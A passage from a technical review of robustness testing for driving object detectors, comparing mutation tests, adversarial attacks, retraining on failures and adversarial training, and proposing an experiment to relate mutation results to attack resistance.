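When half of the points changed, level 1 had little effect on any detector. The detectors kept about 75% of their original mAP at level 2 and less than half at level 5. If the grade is the first level at which a detector clearly loses accuracy, all six get the same grade, so the grade can't identify the most robust one. Higher levels also aren't always harder, since three of the detectors did better at level 5 than at level 4 when only a quarter of the points changed.

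Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari did not run level 6, which would have shown whether the detectors that did best at levels 1 to 5 also resisted attacks best. Even level 6 would not have fully tested semantic mutation, because none of the levels involves changing which objects are in the scene, although removing outer points does resemble partly hiding an object.

Another experiment tested whether an object's surroundings matter by enlarging the region in which points were moved. All six detectors lost more accuracy, which fits the idea that detectors rely on context. But enlarging the region also let the points move farther, so context may not fully explain the loss.

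### Resistance to one attack may not extend to another

A mutation result can't predict resistance to attacks in general if detectors that resist one attack are vulnerable to another. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) tests four lidar detectors against several kinds of attack. The table shows how much of its average precision for cars each detector lost on nuScenes.

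| Detector | mAP, original scans | Loss when the attack adds points | Loss when the attack moves points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 58.0 | 3.9% | 65.5% |
| FocalFormer3D | 70.5 | 7.8% | 38.9% |
| PillarNeSt | 66.9 | 32.2% | 20.2% |
| PointPillars | 35.9 | 85.4% | 10.0% |

The two attacks rank the detectors in opposite orders, so any mutation result that predicted resistance to one would predict weakness to the other. The researchers chose attacks to suit different detector designs, which partly explains the reversal. But a real attacker can also choose an attack to suit the detector.

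Resistance to attack also depends on the type of object. The attack that moves points reduced FocalFormer3D's average precision by 38.9% for cars but by 81.5% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Mutation tests that only add cars could not reveal this difference.

Chandorkar and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, which typically lowered performance by less than 2.6%, and concluded that the detectors resist black-box attacks. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one weak attack. Li and colleagues' black-box search, for example, fooled both of its target detectors in most cases. Similarly, *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that an earlier pixel attack reduced the mAP of the detector DETR from 42.1 to 4.1, while a new one with the same pixel limits and number of steps reduced it to 0.97.

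Even training against attacks may help only with similar ones. *AdROD* (2026) compares driving detectors trained on different attacks and finds that they are less robust when the test attack differs from the training attack. In a test that targeted stop signs, a detector trained on attacks against people did noticeably worse than one trained on attacks against stop signs. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that such training usually depends on a particular attack goal and a particular limit on the changes. If resistance doesn't always carry over between attacks, it is less likely to carry over reliably from added cars to patches.

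### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test needs at least ten detectors with the same type of sensor, and preferably about 30. If the experiment measures a partial correlation of 0.6, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9 with ten detectors, or from about 0.3 to 0.8 with 30.

The detectors should come from different design families. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) shows that four recent detectors lose accuracy similarly as corruption increases, which would leave little difference to rank. Related detectors can also share weaknesses, so 20 versions of YOLO would provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated detectors. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch made to fool YOLOv5 worked on YOLOv2 in 87% of cases, while patches made to fool YOLO detectors worked on Faster R-CNN in only 4% to 30%.

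The experiment would have these steps:

1. Choose 500 labelled street scenes that none of the detectors saw in training, and measure each detector's accuracy on them.
2. Make the same random mutants for every detector, by adding cars and pedestrians, repainting vehicles and removing objects. Have people check a sample of the failures for false alarms, and use control edits to measure the effect of the editing itself.
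3. Attack each detector directly on the same 500 scenes. Include pixel changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels, patches of several sizes, and guided searches over the same mutations with 10, 100 and 1,000 tries.
4. Rank the detectors by mutation failure rate and by attack success rate, and calculate the partial correlation with accuracy on the original scenes held constant.
5. Repeat the calculation on new scenes.

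The researchers should test attacks of several strengths, because an attack that defeats every detector or none of them doesn't show which are more resistant. They should also attack each detector directly, because reusing attacks made for YOLOv5 would make unrelated detectors look more secure than they are.

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019), which introduced MetaOD, points out that detectors usually recognise different numbers of objects in the same image. If the experiment counts failures only on the objects that each detector originally found, a weak detector gets an easier test because it found only the easy objects. The main result should therefore use existing objects that every detector found in the original scene, with added objects counted separately.

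The share of objects lost is also a better measure than the drop in points of average precision. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports that some small YOLO models lost far fewer points than larger ones. One reason is that the smallest models started about 20 points lower, so they had less to lose.

The researchers should choose one main comparison in advance, because four mutation operators, three attacks and four strengths give 48 correlations, and two or three of them would probably look significant by chance. The computing time is manageable. With 30 detectors, 500 scenes and 1,000 tries per scene, the longest search takes 15 million runs, or about 17 days on one machine at a tenth of a second per run.

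| Result with accuracy held constant | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Strong positive correlation for several kinds of attack | Mutation results can help choose which detectors to attack first |
| Positive correlation only for searches over the same mutations | Mutation results say something about changes to the scene, but not about pixel attacks or patches |
| Correlation disappears once accuracy is held constant | Ordinary accuracy predicts resistance equally well |
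| Correlation close to zero, with a narrow range | Mutation and attack tests measure separate properties |
| Negative correlation | Choosing the detector with the fewest mutation failures would tend to pick one that is easier to attack |
| A wide range that includes zero | The experiment needs more detectors |

Even a strong correlation would only help rank detectors. If attacks succeed against the ten detectors in 80% to 99% of cases, the most resistant one is still easy to attack.

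### What a tester can report today

Until someone runs such an experiment, a tester should report mutation results and attack results separately.

| Claim | Is a mutation test enough? |
|---|---|
| "The detector missed 2% of the pedestrians we added to these scenes." | Yes, if people have checked the failures |
| "The detector can miss a pedestrian beside a white van." | Yes, if at least one such failure is valid |
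| "Someone could cause this miss by parking a white van there." | No, the tester has to reproduce the failure with real objects and sensors |
| "Detector A is harder to attack than detector B." | No, this needs the same attack test on both |
| "The detector resists adversarial patches." | No, this needs patch attacks designed for this detector |
| "The car is secure against attacks on its perception." | No, this needs attacks on the complete system |

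The second claim is also useful for security work because it gives attack testers a specific weakness to try to reproduce. An attacker may need only an ordinary van to exploit it. Passing the mutation test doesn't give comparable assurance that the module resists attack.

An attack test should state its threat model and how many tries the attacker gets. It should include patches in rain and at night as well as in clear daylight. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found that patches combined with natural noise did more harm than patches alone, although it tested ten image classifiers, not object detectors.

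The last claim in the table can fail even if the detector is robust, for example because the planner reacts badly to a correct detection. The claim may also hold with a weak detector, since another part of the system may recognise the attack. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a check that compares the outputs of two networks flagged every attacked image in one test. An attacker who knows about such a check can try to fool both networks at once, so the attack test has to include that case.

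## Retraining on the failures and testing again

A tester can add the valid failures, with correct labels, to the training data and train the detector further. The detector then usually scores higher on similar mutants, but this doesn't show that it has become better at finding real pedestrians. The tester therefore needs a procedure that distinguishes the two kinds of improvement.

### A procedure for retraining

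1. Sort the failures by cause. More training may help a detector that keeps missing vans, but it won't correct a wrong label on a seed or a planner that reacts badly to correct detections.
2. Remove the false alarms, since a wrong label would teach the detector a mistake.
3. Divide the failures by seed, and preferably by drive. Mutants of one seed share a street, so they should all go to training or all go to testing.
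4. Train the detector further on a mixture of the original images and the training failures. Train a second copy for equally long on the original images alone, and a third on random mutants.
5. Run the old detector and all three copies on the four test sets below.

The second copy shows how much of the gain comes from longer training, and the third whether it was worth selecting failures.

| Test set | What a tester may mistake for progress without it |
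|---|---|
| Unmutated images | A gain on mutants that costs accuracy in ordinary traffic |
| New mutants of the same kind, from unused seeds | Memorised training images |
| Other kinds of mutation, and the same kind made with another tool | Skill at one particular edit |
| Real recordings of the condition | Skill at recognising edited images |

If testers check the same test sets after each round of retraining, their choices gradually adapt to those sets. One set of seeds is therefore worth keeping untouched until the end.

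### Learning the traces of the edit

If a tool leaves a faint seam around every van it pastes, a detector retrained on those images can learn to treat the seam as a sign of a vehicle. It will then detect vans that the same tool pastes into new scenes but still miss real ones.

Researchers who make artificial training images have known about this problem for years. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) warns that naive pasting leaves flaws in the image, and that models learn these flaws instead of what the object looks like. *DeePaste* (2021) attributes poor results on real data to the same kind of flaw.

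The same can happen with the image-wide traces that generative editors leave. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studied networks that detect AI-edited images. What networks learned from these traces did not carry over to images without them, whereas networks trained without the traces still partly succeeded on images that had them. Detecting edits is a different task from detecting cars, so this shows only that networks can learn such traces.

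A tester can add control edits to the training data so that the traces no longer indicate that an object has appeared or disappeared.

Lu and colleagues' results fit this concern. They edited images to test traffic-light detectors, then retrained four types of detector on the original training images plus a fifth of the edited ones. The mAP on edited test images rose by an average of 67.5%. On unedited images from one dataset, it rose by 1.4% for three types and fell by 3.6% for Faster R-CNN.

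The researchers also retrained two of the detector types without the edits that people had judged unnatural. On the full set of edited tests, these detectors mostly scored slightly lower than those trained on all the edits. The full set includes unnatural images, so the detectors trained on all the edits may have benefited from learning the flaws in those images. On unedited images, removing the unnatural edits from training made little difference. The researchers did not separately test the detectors on real rain or fog, which would have shown whether the 67.5% gain was useful on the road.

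### MetaOD's small experiment

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* reports one of the earliest retraining experiments with an object detector. The researchers trained a small detector, SSD MobileNet, on 900 street photographs from BDD100K for 200,000 steps. MetaOD, which pastes extra objects into photographs, then made 18,707 mutants on which the detector failed. The researchers continued training for 10,000 steps in three ways and tested on 100 unmutated photographs:

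| Training images | Average mAP |
|---|---|
| The 900 photographs | 9.3 |
| The photographs and 900 failures | 10.5 |
| The photographs and 900 unselected mutants | 8.6 |

The design includes both controls, and the difference between failures and unselected mutants suggests that selection matters. But a detector with an mAP of 9.3 still makes so many ordinary errors that a gain of 1.2 points is little evidence about repairing a good one. Shetty and colleagues' YOLOv3 scored about 50 on the same dataset, although the two studies may calculate mAP differently. The weaker detector was also trained on each photograph more than 10,000 times, so it had probably memorised much of its small training set.

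The test set is also small. If it contained only three trains, for example, detecting one more of them could raise the mean over ten classes by about 3 points.

Each mutant kept its seed's labels, so the inserted objects were unlabelled, and training penalised the detector for correctly reporting an inserted car. A tester can avoid this by labelling the inserted objects. The experiment also did not measure whether the retrained detector failed on fewer new mutants, although such failures were the fault that MetaOD had found.

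### YOLOv3 on three datasets

Shetty and colleagues used their search for an object's worst appearance to make training images for YOLOv3. They retrained only the last two or three layers and compared the result with a copy that received the same extra training on real photographs. The table shows the mAP of detectors trained on COCO and tested on real photographs from three datasets, including UnRel, which contains objects in unusual situations.

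| Training | COCO | PASCAL VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 46.1 | 66.4 | 39.0 |
| Extra training on real photographs | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| One object edited, appearance unrestricted | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| Two objects edited, one round | 46.9 | 67.4 | 39.8 |
| Two objects edited, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment, which alters whole images | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
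| AutoAugment and two edited objects | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

Retraining on unrestricted edits made the detector worse on all three datasets, probably because many of the edited objects no longer looked real. This is good evidence for removing false alarms before retraining. The result differs from the traffic-light one, perhaps because an unnatural picture of a red light still shows a red light, while an unrestricted edit can destroy the object.

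One round of retraining on the restricted edits improved detectors by 0.5 to 1.0 points over extra training on real photographs. Four rounds gained up to 2.0 points, but those detectors also trained for longer. AutoAugment, which changes whole images without searching for the detector's weaknesses, did nearly as well as four rounds. Combining the two methods worked best, so the edits provided a benefit beyond that of AutoAugment alone.

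Retraining raised the mAP from 74.0 to 75.0 on PASCAL VOC and from 42.9 to 45.0 on UnRel. The gains were smaller for driving, from 50.7 to 51.4 on BDD100K and from 34.7 to 35.1 on street scenes from Chinese cities. Those figures come from edits meant to make the detector miss objects. Edits that also aimed for wrong labels, which looked less realistic on BDD100K, left the mAP almost unchanged, at 50.8 on BDD100K and 34.6 on the Chinese street scenes.

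### Lidar systems that share data

*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* reports much larger gains. Its V2XGen tool adds, removes and moves vehicles in laser scans from several cars. The researchers randomly split a benchmark's test scans in half, retrained six systems on mutants of one half, and tested them on the other half with and without mutations.

The table gives average precision on the V2X-Real dataset, averaged over three repetitions. In early fusion, vehicles share their raw laser points. In late fusion, each vehicle detects objects first and shares the results. CooTest is an earlier tool that simulates bad weather and communication problems but does not add or move objects.

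| System and test scans | Before | After V2XGen | After random mutants | After CooTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, mutated | 65.9 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| Early fusion, unmutated | 56.9 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 60.7 |
| Late fusion, mutated | 61.6 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| Late fusion, unmutated | 54.9 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 62.1 |

V2XGen's guided search gave the best result in every row, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. On mutated scans, late fusion gained 9.9 points from retraining with guided search, 8.6 with random mutants, and 8.8 with CooTest, which does not change which vehicles are in the scene.

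One explanation is that all three methods gave the systems new labelled scans from the benchmark's test drives. If the random split put neighbouring scans from one drive into different halves, the systems also trained on almost the same streets they were later tested on. The comparison does not include retraining on the first half without any mutations, which would have measured this effect. Splitting the scans by drive would have reduced the effect.

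Before retraining, all six systems scored lower on the unmutated V2X-Real scans than on the mutated ones, so the gains on unmutated scans are the more useful result. However, those gains come from the same benchmark and don't show how the systems would do in another city.

### Fine-tuning judged in real weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the steering network from their Volkswagen Passat experiment, which is not an object detector, and tested it in real bad weather. They made one altered copy of each training image, with a randomly chosen effect such as noise, blur or simulated rain, and trained the network on the copies and the originals. They then drove the street three times in each condition with each network.

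The fine-tuned network completed all 15 drives. The original network completed all three drives in ordinary conditions and one of three on a wet road, but none with mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare. The fine-tuned network also stayed slightly closer to the intended path than the original in ordinary conditions, so the drives showed no loss of performance there.

The training effects included simulated raindrops, sun glare and splatter, but no wet road, so the wet-road result of three completed drives against one is the clearest sign that the training helped with a condition it did not include. That result rests on only six drives. Training and testing also used the same street, in different seasons, and the comparison did not include a network trained for equally long on unaltered images.

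The drives also show why simulated conditions can't replace real ones. The original network had completed a shorter part of the street with simulated raindrops at the highest severity, but it failed on all three drives with real raindrops.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, show what a similar test could look like for object detectors. They trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. They measured

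drop = (mAP in clear weather − mAP in the condition) ÷ mAP in clear weather

The largest drop was 62.9%, at night. A tester who has retrained on artificial fog could run the original and retrained detectors on the same real fog images. That comparison is cleaner than the drop, which also includes any effect of switching datasets. Results for individual classes need more recordings, since the fog images contain only 23 buses and the night images only 22 trucks.

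### Training against attacks

Adversarial training applies the same idea to deliberate attacks. Instead of collecting failures once, the training software searches for a new attack on the current network at every step. If w stands for the network's weights and δ for a small change to the pixels, training chooses w to minimise

average over the training images of [maximum over allowed δ of loss(P_w(x + δ), y)]

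where the loss measures how far the output is from the correct boxes and labels. The inner search looks for the most damaging δ, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. Shetty and colleagues' repeated rounds have a similar structure, with an object's appearance in place of δ.

The method usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC. The backbone is the part of the network that extracts features, and developers normally train it on image classification first. The attacks could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 of 255 levels.

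| Training | mAP, ordinary images | Under attacks on labels | Under attacks on box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, standard backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, backbone already trained against attacks | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

Starting with a robust backbone cut the loss in ordinary accuracy from 21.9 points to 10.7 and made the detector more resistant to attack. Reusing calculations from the attack kept the computation needed to adapt the detector close to that of standard training. But an attacker could still reduce the mAP to 32.2.

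Retesting with a stronger attack matters as much here as after mutation training. The developers of the defence RobustDet had reported an mAP of 41.5 under attack. Li and colleagues kept the same limit on pixel changes but used smaller attack steps, and the score fell to 0.7. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes RobustDet as better than adversarial training on both ordinary and attacked images, without taking this result into account.

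Newer work tries to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that recognise places, not objects. On one of these networks, the new method raised the share of correct matches under attack from zero to 47.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.6 points. Plain adversarial training did better under attack only after ordinary accuracy had fallen by 14.3 points.

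*LipSSD* instead limits how strongly a detector's features can react to any small change. If g is the constrained part of the network, the limit is

size of [g(x + δ) − g(x)] ≤ L × size of δ

where L is a fixed number. On the driving dataset KITTI, an attack on box positions reduced an ordinary SSD detector's mAP from 79.8 to 27.5. One constrained version scored 80.0 on ordinary images and 63.8 under the same attack, without any adversarial training. The attack was weak if spread over the picture, changing each colour value by about a seventh of a brightness level. Concentrated on an object 20 pixels wide and high, it could change them by about 7 levels. The constraint also doesn't come free everywhere. On PASCAL VOC, the same version scored 65.1 on ordinary images, compared with 78.7 for the standard detector.

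### Whether one repair helps with the other problem

*SABER* (2025) tested whether training against pixel attacks protects a detector from a changed scene. The researchers fine-tuned BEVDet, a camera-based driving detector, for two epochs with pixel attacks in 10% of the training data. They then inserted an object they had designed to fool the original BEVDet. The retrained detector still lost a substantial part of its accuracy, even though the object was not designed for it. Two epochs is light training, so more thorough training might work better.

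There is some evidence that adversarial training helps with changes that don't alter what is in the scene. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a driving network trained against attacks also made smaller errors under six corruptions, including snow, frost and noise. That network plans a path, so the result doesn't show whether a detector trained this way would find more of the pedestrians added to a scene.

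There is even less evidence on whether retraining on mutated images helps a detector resist pixel attacks or patches. The MetaOD, YOLOv3, V2XGen and Passat experiments all report accuracy or driving performance after retraining, but not resistance to these attacks. Shetty and colleagues did attack their retrained detectors, but with further appearance changes. Training on the results kept improving accuracy, which suggests that the search was still finding weaknesses. To test resistance to pixel attacks, researchers could run the same attack on the detector before and after mutation training, and on the copy trained only on real images.
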